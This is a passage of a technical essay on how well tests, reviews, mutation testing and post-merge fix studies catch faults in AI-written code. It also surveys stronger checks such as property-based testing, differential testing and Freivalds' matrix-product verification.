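They also let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong support for the method. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program with 10,469 failures raises the first average, which would otherwise be 173. So voting works very well against one bad program but much less well against a mistake that several programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

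### When one model writes both the code and the tests

An agent that misunderstands a task can repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write short programs from task descriptions, kept the faulty programs, and asked the model that wrote each one for tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

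The model's tests detected about 14% of the faults when it wrote them in the same conversation, just after the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation and saw only the task description. Showing it the code as well as the description lowered detection by about 13 percentage points. Adding the description when the model already had the code raised detection by only about two points, so the model seems to have taken the expected results mainly from what the code did. Asking it to reason step by step, or to check its own tests afterwards, didn't help.

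Coverage would not have revealed the difference, because nearly all the sets of tests ran more than 90% of the lines.

Hiding the code is an easy improvement, but the model still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers chose the hardest available fault for each task, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. They also didn't have a different model write the tests, which would have helped show how many of the remaining misses came from a shared misunderstanding. Zietsman argues that a reviewer from another model family makes errors less correlated but doesn't supply a rule that both models lack.

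A test can miss a fault by never running an input that triggers it, or by running one and not flagging the wrong answer. In a related experiment, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*) collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in programs written by five models. AI-written tests triggered a wrong answer for roughly a third of the faults but flagged only 1 to 2%. Replacing the tests' expected results with ones a model wrote from the task description, without seeing the code, raised detection by only about 6.6 percentage points on average.

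Half of the original programs came from descriptions that someone had deliberately made vague or incomplete, so some of the "faults" may be fair readings of a bad description.

### Planting faults to measure a team's own miss rate

None of these rates transfers directly to another team, but a team can measure its own. An organiser could take 30 trusted changes, seed one fault in each, and send them through the usual tests and review along with ordinary work. The reviewers don't know which changes these are, and the organiser makes sure none of them is merged. If the process accepts 9 of the 30, the estimated miss rate is 30%.

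The seeds go through the tests and then the review, so this measures the combined miss rate directly, without multiplying separate rates. If the result is used in the formula at the start of this section, w must be the share of changes that are wrong before the tests, and f must cover false alarms from both checks.

Thirty seeds give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for 9 out of 30 is about 17% to 48%, and narrowing it to 5 percentage points on either side would take around 320 seeds. Even if the process had caught all 30, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, based on the 3/n bound.

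Seeding can also estimate how many real faults remain, much as biologists estimate the fish in a lake by releasing some marked ones and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Say a team plants S faults in a program and its checks find s of them, along with n real faults. If real and seeded faults are equally easy to find, then n is the same share of all the real faults as s is of S:

estimated real faults = n × S / s

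estimated real faults remaining = n × (S − s) / s

Suppose the checks find 21 of 30 seeded faults and 14 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the estimate is 20 real faults, so 6 remain. Uncertainty in the miss rate alone puts the number remaining between 3 and 13. The assumption of equal difficulty could cause a larger error. If the real faults are only half as easy to find as the seeded ones, there were 40 of them and 26 remain.

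A version without seeds compares two checks that have examined the same code. If one finds a faults, the other finds b, and c faults are found by both, the estimated total is a × b / c. This assumes that the checks are independent, so the estimate is too low when they tend to miss the same faults. With 100 faults, half easy and half hard as in the earlier example, the tests find 80, the reviewer finds 50, and about 47 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 85. The two checks have found 83 between them, so the estimate implies that 2 remain, but the true number is 17. A large overlap between two reviewers' lists can mean that they have found nearly everything or that they look for the same things.

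### How little a small trial can establish

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared several ways of running AI code review on eight files with planted defects. One set-up looked at each file once. Another took a second look, revising its own findings. Each reviewed every file three times:

| File | One look | Two looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
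| 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 14 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

A standard test on 14 and 22 out of 24 gives a p-value of 0.017, so a difference this large would be rare if the two set-ups were equally good. But the test treats the 24 reviews as independent, and repeated reviews of one file mostly agree with each other. Counting by file, the second set-up did better on five and tied on three. If there were no real difference, each of those five would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five going the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would have taken six out of six to get below it.

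Most of the gap arose before the second look. The two-look set-up found the defect in 20 of its 24 reviews on the first look, and the second look added 2 more. A third set-up, with identical instructions for its first look, found it in only 15 on that look. Running the same procedure again could therefore change the result by more than the second look did.

Kwon concludes that the trial was too small to show whether second looks help. If the second set-up did better on 60% of files and never did worse, a trial with eight files would reach significance only 31.5% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take twelve files, or 25 if the second set-up did better on only 30% of files.

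The same problem affects the faults a team seeds. Showing ten seeded faults to three reviewers each also produces 30 results. If the reviewers nearly always agree, those results give little more information than 10 would, and a 30% miss rate then has a confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. Adding different faults narrows the interval more than repeating reviews of the same ones.

### Testing the tests with small edits

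*Mutation testing* automates seeding to measure how well a set of tests catches faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small edit, such as `>` changed to `>=` or a 3 changed to a 4. It then runs the tests on each copy, or *mutant*. If a test gives a different result than it did on the original, it has *killed* the mutant. In the cinema function from an earlier section, changing `>` to `>=` stops the program from selling the last seat. A test for buying the last seat kills this mutant. If no test kills it, the developer knows which test to add.

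The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill, not counting *equivalent* mutants. These behave like the original code on every input, so no test can kill them. No program can recognise all equivalent mutants, so a person often has to decide which of the surviving mutants are equivalent.

A high score is plainly good evidence that the tests notice small edits. What it says about real faults depends on two assumptions, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that a program by a competent author is either correct or close to a correct one. With this assumption, tests can prove a program correct:

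1. The program passes all the tests, and the tests distinguish it from every nearby program that behaves differently.
2. By the hypothesis, either the program is correct or some nearby program is.
3. Suppose a nearby program is the correct one. It gives the right answer on every test, and so does the original, so the tests don't distinguish the two.
4. By step 1, the two must then behave identically on every input, so the original is correct as well.

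This assumes that the author wouldn't write a wrong program to pass the tests, so it avoids the earlier result that someone can do so for any finite set of tests.

Because the author may have made several mistakes at once, there are usually far too many nearby programs to try. The second assumption, the *coupling effect*, is that tests that catch all the single small edits will also catch the more complex faults built from them. Budd and colleagues proved a version of this for decision tables, which list what to do for each combination of yes-or-no conditions. With some restrictions, tests that distinguish a table from every version with one entry changed also distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. They also give a counterexample in which the result fails because two rules have the same actions. For ordinary programs, the coupling effect needs to be checked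 by experiment.

The leap-year function that checks only `year % 4 == 0` shows how both assumptions can fail. Tests for 2022, 2023 and 2024 kill the usual mutants, such as `% 2` or `!= 0`. The function passes these tests but wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The correct version has two more conditions, and small edits to the existing condition don't lead anyone to test 1900.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI authors

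The coupling effect holds fairly well for faults in human-written code. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) gives the breakdown from an earlier study of 357 real faults in Java programs. Of the faults, 262 (73%) were coupled to ordinary mutants, and another 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of edit to produce a coupled mutant. The other 63 (18%) were not coupled to mutants.

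The competent programmer hypothesis looks weaker if "close to correct" means one edit away. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two studies of real faults. More than 70% of the faults in one study and more than 50% in the other involved more than two places in the code. Many human faults therefore differ from any single small edit, but tests aimed at small edits still catch most of them.

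AI authors may differ in both respects. Most of the wrong changes that Yu and colleagues sorted by hand had faulty logic or solved only part of the problem, and few were the boundary mistakes that small edits imitate best. An agent can also write clean code for the wrong method, as in the programs that calculated the wrong circle, and no typical mutant of such a program is correct.

Hamidi and colleagues go further and conclude that artificial faults don't couple with AI-written ones. Tests chosen for their mutation score made only 32% of the AI faults produce a wrong answer, compared with 39% for tests chosen for branch coverage. The 32% can't be compared with the 73% for human faults, because the researchers discarded every AI fault that a quarter or more of the tests could trigger, then kept only the hardest one for each task and model. Tests would probably trigger few human faults selected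 in the same way. The chosen tests also had to match only the mutation score of the larger pool they came from, which could be well below 100%. It is still unclear whether AI faults are less coupled to artificial ones than human faults are.

The practical difficulty in seeding faults is making them hard enough to catch. Kwon's scoring model rejected every fabricated claim at all three intended levels of difficulty, so the results gave no information about harder ones. Language models can help write harder faults, as they did for Yu and colleagues. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes mutants that a model writes to get past the existing tests, with a much larger set of tests to confirm that they are real faults.

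However, a fault can be hard to find without resembling the ones that agents make by accident. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore compares the tests that detect a mutant with the tests that detect a real bug. A team could make the same comparison using faults that its own checks missed and somebody found later. Those faults are also good candidates for seeding because they have already passed the team's checks, provided the reviewers haven't seen them before.

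## What happens to AI-written changes after they are merged

Some faults that survive review are found later, when someone has to repair or undo the change. Four recent studies use such repairs to compare agents' merged changes with people's. In one, agents' changes needed more fixes. In two, they mostly looked a little safer, and in the fourth there was no clear difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers linked a fix to the change that made it necessary. None of the studies could count undiscovered faults.

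### Fixes within 30 days

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) has the most careful count of bug fixes that follow merged AI-written changes. The researchers studied pull requests by five coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. They counted a merged change as followed by a fix if, within 30 days, the project merged a bug fix that edited at least one of the same files. They excluded files that nearly every pull request edits, such as changelogs.

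Of 4,505 agent changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had such a candidate. Frequently edited files get fixes for many reasons, so the researchers checked whether each later pull request repaired something the earlier one had introduced. Two of them labelled 50 pairs by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. Only 4.5% of the agents' changes had a verified fix. A researcher checked 60 of the model's positive verdicts and agreed with 54.

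The researchers compared agent and human changes from the same months. Of the 2,012 agent changes, 3.68% had a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes were rare, this means an agent's change was about 1.6 times as likely to need one. The difference amounts to one or two extra fixes per hundred changes.

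The 4.5% is a minimum because it leaves out fixes that took more than 30 days, edited only files the agent had not changed, or arrived as part of a larger change. The count could miss the double charge from the payment example because the fault appeared some weeks after the merge. It could also miss it if a developer repaired the fault in the payment service instead of in `pay`, since that repair might not edit any file the agent had changed. Half of the counted fixes came within the first week, so the count mostly reflects faults that people run into quickly.

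Little that a reviewer could see when merging a change predicted a later fix. The clearest predictor was the number of commits (saved sets of edits) in the pull request. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix, while time under review made no significant difference. Perhaps difficult tasks take more attempts and leave more faults. Whatever the reason, a change that took an agent many commits probably deserves a closer look.

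### Reverts and traced bugs

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, examined individual commits in an archive of more than 180 million repositories and measured two outcomes for three agents. The first is how often someone reverts (undoes) a commit. The second is how often an agent wrote the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. If an agent wrote 10% of a project's commits and caused a proportionate share of the bugs, it should also have written about 10% of those preceding commits. A ratio of actual to expected share below 1 means that the agent wrote fewer of them than expected.

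| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Share of commits preceding a human bug fix, relative to the expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

Claude Code and Aider look safer than people on both measures. OpenHands has the higher revert rate. Khosravani and Mockus think this may be because people often use it in new projects, where experimental commits are more common.

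The ratios in the last column count only fixes by people, so they look more impressive than they are, because agents often repair their own work. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes. People opened 27.4% of those fixes, compared with 89.1% of the fixes to people's changes.

Suppose a project has 1,000 faulty commits, 100 by agents and 900 by people, in proportion to how many commits each group wrote. With those shares, people would fix about 27 of the agents' faults and 802 of their own. Agents' commits would precede 27 of the 829 human fixes, or 3.3%, instead of the expected 10%. The ratio would be 0.33 even though agents and people were equally error-prone. This matches Claude Code's ratio exactly, but partly by luck, since the shares come from pull requests and very few of those were by Claude Code. Still, a ratio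 this low is not enough to show that an agent makes fewer mistakes.

The revert rates are also weak evidence, because a team can fix a fault without reverting the change. If an agent can write a repair in a few minutes, the team has less reason to revert.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same Python projects and periods. It identifies the ones that introduced bugs using SZZ, a method that finds the lines changed by a bug fix and looks up which earlier commit last edited them. The study divides each project's time using agents into four equal periods. In every period, a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's contained a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and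 its size there was negligible.

SZZ makes many mistakes. In an evaluation that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, the version they used found 67% of the commits that had introduced bugs, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced one. Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. If 8% of one group's changes and 12% of the other's introduced a bug, SZZ with these error rates would flag about 16% of the first group and 18% of the second. A relative difference of 50% would then appear to be 14%.

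Random errors would shrink a difference but not normally reverse it, so the result is still some evidence against the finding that agents' changes need more fixes. It would be weaker evidence if the errors affected one group more than the other. For example, the agents' pull requests touched slightly fewer files, so unrelated fixes were less likely to touch the same files.

### A company that doubled its output

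*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. Output roughly doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

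Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If the drop in human review had let many more faults through, we would expect developers to have undone or repaired more of the AI-written changes.

Reverts didn't become a larger share of all pull requests. To look for repairs, the researchers checked whether a merged change's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened more often after AI-written changes. But developers who use AI heavily are busy, so they open more pull requests of every kind. The researchers therefore also counted new features as a comparison, since faults in earlier changes don't prompt developers to write new features.

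| What the same author opened within 7 days | Base rate | Increase after an AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| A bug fix | 45.5% | 5.3 percentage points |
| A new feature | 58.0% | 4.8 percentage points |

The direct estimate of the difference between the two increases was 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.78). At 14 days it was 0.6 points, also indistinguishable from zero.

This comparison sensibly removes the effect of busyness, but it can't detect a small excess of faults. Nearly half of all changes were followed by a fix from the same author within a week, and most of those fixes were presumably unrelated to the change. The p-value implies a 95% interval of very roughly −2 to +2.5 percentage points, which is compatible with the excess of 1.3 points over 30 days that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. The company figures also leave out fixes by the author's coworkers.

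Another result may suggest more faults, and is at least consistent with them. By April 2026, AI use had raised developers' output of bug fixes to an estimated 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without data from the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out some decline.

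### Why the results differ

| Study | Agents' work covered | Sign of a fault | Time for it to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests by five agents, to July 2025 | A later fix that a person or model confirmed as related | 30 days |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits by three agents, to autumn 2025 | A revert, or a human fix to the same file | No fixed limit |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Python pull requests by five agents, to November 2025 | A later fix to the same lines | No fixed limit |
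| He and colleagues (company) | Pull requests at one company, to April 2026 | Any fix by the same author in the same repository | 7 or 14 days |

The first and third studies use the same public collection of agents' pull requests but get different results, which probably depend heavily on how each study links a fix to its cause. In the first study, about four in five candidate fixes for agents' changes were not verified fixes. Neither SZZ nor the company's data allowed such a check.

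Agents also get different kinds of tasks than people do. Khosravani and Mockus report that 43.0% of agents' pull requests added features, compared with 29.4% of people's. In direct commits, the three agents they examined did more bug fixing than people in the same projects. The kind of work seems to depend more on how a team uses an agent than on which agent it uses. Devin added features in 45% of its pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits.

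A new feature adds behaviour that nobody has used yet, so it will plausibly need more repairs than a small fix. This would make agents look worse in pull requests and better in commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes within the same projects but didn't match them by task, so part of their 1.62 may come from the kind of work agents did.

All of these agents are old by the standards of December 2026. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests with a bug-inducing commit fell between the second and third periods, and suggest that better models may be one reason. But there had also been less time to discover faults in the later changes. Only the company's data extend into 2026, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of new models from that of developers using AI more.

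Agents' pull requests in 2025 probably needed fixing somewhat more often than people's. This conclusion is based on the only one of the four studies that checked whether each fix belonged to the earlier change. The size of the gap is uncertain because that study had just 74 agent changes and 95 human ones with a verified fix.

### Faults that nobody has found

Every count in these studies combines two things:

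share of changes with a recorded fix = share with a fault × chance that someone finds and fixes it in time

A low figure on the left can mean that there are few faults or that few people have noticed them. Suppose that 15 to 20% of merged agent changes were wrong, as in the estimate for SWE-bench Verified. A 4.5% fix rate would mean that people had found and repaired only 23 to 30% of the faulty changes within a month. The real share of faulty changes could be quite different, since the merged changes had passed whatever review the projects gave them and included easier work than the benchmark's, but the fix rate alone doesn't rule out 15 to 20%.

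The chance that a bug is discovered can also differ between the two groups. If people read agents' code less closely after the merge, or use its new features less, they will find fewer of its bugs and the code will look better than it is. Race conditions and information leaks can stay hidden for years, whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

Static analysis can flag possible problems in merged code before a user notices them. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, on the code from before and after each merge. Of the 1,210 fixes, 190 (16%) introduced at least one new warning. These fixes introduced 1,190 new warnings in total, 233 of them from a single change by Cursor.

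Most of the warnings (1,059) were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. Another 83 marked code that needed a security check. SonarQube classed the remaining 48 as bugs and gave 41 of them its highest severity. Even if all 48 bugs were real and each was in a different change, they would affect only 4% of the changes.

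Nearly half of the bug warnings (23) were about calls with the wrong number of arguments. Python stops with an error when it reaches such a call, so if the warnings are right, the projects' tests probably never ran those lines. Cynthia and colleagues had no human-written fixes for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures whether agents do worse than people. SonarQube wouldn't normally detect a fault like the double charge.

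A project's history also omits the errors that an agent corrected along the way. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude had written entirely, including the tests. Leith searched the session transcripts for failing tests that passed after an edit, excluding failures from mutation testing, in which the agent had broken the code on purpose. In 15 of 105 episodes of code writing (14.3%), the agent corrected a real error before committing the code.

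Only four of the 15 errors were in the program itself; eight were in new tests, and three were in older tests that the agent had failed to update after a correct change. The 14.3% therefore reflects the whole process of writing and testing more than how often Claude's program code was wrong. It also includes only errors that the agent's own tests revealed, so it leaves out any misunderstanding that the code and the tests shared.

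Leith also checked what Claude told the user during the sessions. Its diagnoses of problems were accurate 89.3% of the time, and its proposed design fixes 79.4%. These figures come from one user's project, but the lower one is a reason to review an agent's repairs as carefully as its original changes.

### How acceptable changes add up

A program can become harder to change even if no single edit contains a fault. Take an invented pricing function that began as one line and has since had two changes:

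```python
def price(order):
    total = order.subtotal
    if order.customer.is_student:        # first change
        total = total * 0.9
    if order.coupon:                     # second change
        total = total - order.coupon.value
    return total
```

Each change added one short condition and a passing test. But a student with a $5 coupon pays $13.00 for a $20 order, and would pay $13.50 if the two conditions were in the opposite order. Nobody decided which price is right. The next developer has to add a discount for large orders and must work out how it should combine with both existing rules. Four rules form 6 pairs that could interact and 20 rules form 190, but a reviewer who looks at one new condition at a time doesn't see this growth.

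*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to whole projects after they start using an AI assistant. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most of the adopters started using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers compared how the two groups changed over the same months, so they could account for trends that affected both.

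| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but after two months there was no significant gain in speed, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

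Much of this is because the projects had grown. When the researchers also controlled for the amount of code, adopting Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. So the assistant seems to have made projects grow faster and their code somewhat more complex than size alone would explain. Larger programs are still harder to review and change.

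The researchers also estimate that warnings and complexity slow later development. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the speed Cursor added, and it rose far less than that. They think some developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor, which would end the gain even if the code did no harm. Many of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and the agents were early ones, so the percentages may not apply to a large company using a 2026 model.

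Benchmarks can isolate the effect of poor design on later changes by having an agent build on its own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems whose requirements arrive in stages, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent chooses how to organise the program, then has to extend it as new requirements arrive. Ordinary benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified can't measure this effect, because each task starts from code that people wrote and ends after one change.

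None of the 15 agents tested passed every checkpoint of any problem, and the best passed 14.8% of all checkpoints. The code also became longer and less well organised as the agents extended it, even when it passed. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as "eroded", the benchmark's term for code whose structure has decayed. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller amounts.

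The human projects are only a rough standard, because people built them for real users over long periods, and programs that survive long enough to become popular are probably better organised than most. Comparing each program with its own earlier versions is more informative. Models released since the benchmark appeared may do better.

Teams may also gain less from using agents on older code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. If it is, agents that make a team's code more tangled will also become less useful to that team.

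## Getting a stronger guarantee for the parts that need it

Most of a change needs only its tests and a careful read. Where a missed fault would do serious damage, a reviewer can ask for stronger evidence. The options below are ordered roughly from least to most work, although AI systems have recently made some of the later ones much easier.

### Fewer places to check

In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked 8 of the 40 places that could modify some data had an 80% chance of missing the only bad one. If developers let only three functions access that data, the reviewer can read all three. This is called *encapsulation*, and it works best early, while the design is still easy to change.

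A database can do the same for the double charge. Suppose `pay` sends the order number with each request, and the payment service keeps this table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE charges (
    order_id TEXT NOT NULL PRIMARY KEY,
    amount   INTEGER NOT NULL
);
```

A primary key value can't occur twice in a table. If the service adds the row and subtracts the money in a single transaction, so that both happen or neither does, the database rejects a second charge for the same order, whatever `pay` and its callers do. A reviewer can now check "at most one charge per order", which was a global property, by reading one function and one table definition. Whether every order leads to a charge still depends on the rest of the program.

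Some languages provide part of this protection automatically. In Rust, while one piece of code holds a reference that lets it change a value, no other code can access that value. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this rule to reason about Rust functions separately. Programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks in blocks marked `unsafe`, which a reviewer can find with a text search. A presentation by Lean (2026) attributes about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to such code.

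None of this helps against code that bypasses the protection, such as a maintenance script that edits account balances without using the `charges` table.

### Broader tests

An ordinary test checks one input that somebody chose. In a *property-based test*, the developer writes a condition that should hold for every valid input, and a library generates the inputs. Here is one for `pay`, using Hypothesis, a Python library:

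```python
events = st.sampled_from(["answered", "request lost", "answer lost"])

@given(st.lists(events, min_size=3, max_size=3))
def test_at_most_one_charge(network):
    balance = simulate_payment(network, start=100, amount=30)
    assert balance >= 70
```

The helper `simulate_payment` runs `pay` against a stand-in service that follows the list of events. Of the 27 possible lists, 10 make the faulty `pay` charge twice or more, so Hypothesis, which tries 100 inputs by default, would find one almost immediately. It then looks for a simpler input that still fails. But the test catches the fault only because its author thought of "answer lost". With just the other two events, as in the agent's own test, it would pass every time.

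In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write property-based tests for ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. Maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs. One was in cronnext, which lists the times when a scheduled job will run. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the scheduling rules from the manual and compared its output with cronnext's on random schedules. For a job set to run every second day of the week from Sunday, cronnext wrongly included midnight on Monday.

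Writing the tests with Claude Opus 5 cost about $2.20 per feature. Sorting the results takes more work, because only 9 of 30 sampled failures were real faults. These programs are mature and widely used, so the study shows that AI-written tests can find faults that years of use had missed, but not how well they work on new AI-written code.

Property-based tests don't replace hand-picked ones. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) tried both on 16 faulty solutions to short programming problems. Each kind exposed 11 of the faults, and together they exposed 13.

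*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same input and compares the results, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compared AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests with the human fixes. One agent had to stop SymPy, a mathematics library, from wrongly reporting imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The agent's change skipped the check whenever the option was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. A generated test that created such a point gave different results with the agent's change and the human fix.

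A difference isn't necessarily a fault. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the comparison flagged 260 of 877 changes. Of the 77 that Wang and colleagues inspected, 22 were wrong, 4 were right, and 51 remained uncertain, mostly because the issue descriptions didn't give enough detail to judge them.

A reviewer seldom has a human fix to compare with, but can compare the changed program with the old version. If the change should only reorganise code or make it faster, any difference in results is suspicious. If it fixes a bug, the results should differ only in the cases that the bug affected. The old version can't help check a new feature.

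*Metamorphic testing* is for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester checks a relation between several runs instead of judging each result by itself (*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, opening a new road should never make the shortest route longer.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) applied this to AI-written models that choose the best plan under limits such as a budget. Raising the budget must not make the best plan worse, and if all requirements drop to zero, the cost should too. The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models and detected 56.1% of the main kinds of error that the researchers introduced. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that each number has the right label, such as "capacity" or "cost". When an AI system did the labelling,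 only 23.2% of the alarms on models with the right final answer were real defects.

Li and Hai also prove that such tests miss some errors. If one number is wrong by a constant factor, for example because somebody confused units, changing that number still moves the result in the right direction. The bond function with the wrong calendar convention would also pass, since its interest still doubles when the principal does.

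### Testing every input

When there are few enough inputs, a program can try them all. The leap-year function is an easy case:

```python
for year in range(1, 4001):
    assert is_leap(year) == calendar.isleap(year)
```

This takes a fraction of a second and fails at year 100. Only 30 of the 4,000 years expose the fault, so a test of 100 random years would miss it almost half the time.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports testing a control algorithm at 320 cases per second per processor core. At that rate, 32 cores can test a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags on all 2^27 possible inputs, about 134 million, in under four hours. Most of the testing time was spent working out the expected results. The algorithm alone could run about a million cases per second per core, but even then 32 cores would need about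 18,000 years to cover every pair of 32-bit numbers.

Ashmore also suggests testing one important part of the input space completely. A safety monitor might have billions of possible inputs but only a few million that should trigger a shutdown, and a team can test all of those. The team would still have to consider false shutdowns separately.

Even an exhaustive test needs correct expected results, and a function that also reads the clock or a database has inputs beyond its parameters.

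### Checking each result

When an answer is much easier to check than to produce, the program can check every answer before using it, so nobody has to show that the code producing the answers is correct.

The classic example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose a program multiplies two n-by-n matrices A and B and returns C. Multiplying them again by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test instead does the following:

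1. Toss a coin for each entry of a column r of n numbers, making it 0 or 1.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

Each round takes at most 3n² multiplications. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. Here is a wrong one:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 **51**]

The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the test rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both products are (19, 43), so the test misses the error. Two of the four possible columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

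At least half of the columns expose any wrong C, however large the matrices. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has an entry d that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d × r_j + s

where s depends only on the other coin tosses. Toss the coin for r_j last. If s is 0, then r_j = 1 makes the sum d, which isn't 0. If s isn't 0, then r_j = 0 leaves the sum at s. Either way, at least one of the two equally likely outcomes makes A(Br) and Cr differ.

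A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If the tosses are independent, it passes 20 rounds with probability at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, those 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing the product.

Testing on a random sample of uses gives a bound only if the sample resembles future use. Here the bound relies on the checker's own random choices, so it holds for every wrong product, however the mistake arose. The bound requires exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the checker has to allow small differences, so an error smaller than the allowance can pass.

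Many everyday programs have simpler checks. A backup tool can decompress each file it compresses and compare the result with the original. The shop can compare its orders each night with the payment service's record of charges, which would reveal the double charges even if nobody had thought about lost answers. Both checks cover only the results they are run on, and someone has to decide what happens when a check fails. Result checking is a good choice when the code is complicated, the check is simple, and there is time to check before the result does harm.

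### Proof by machine

A proof checker applies the same idea to reasoning. An AI system can search for a proof by any method, because the checker, a smaller program, verifies the finished proof. A proof that passes covers every input that the specification allows.

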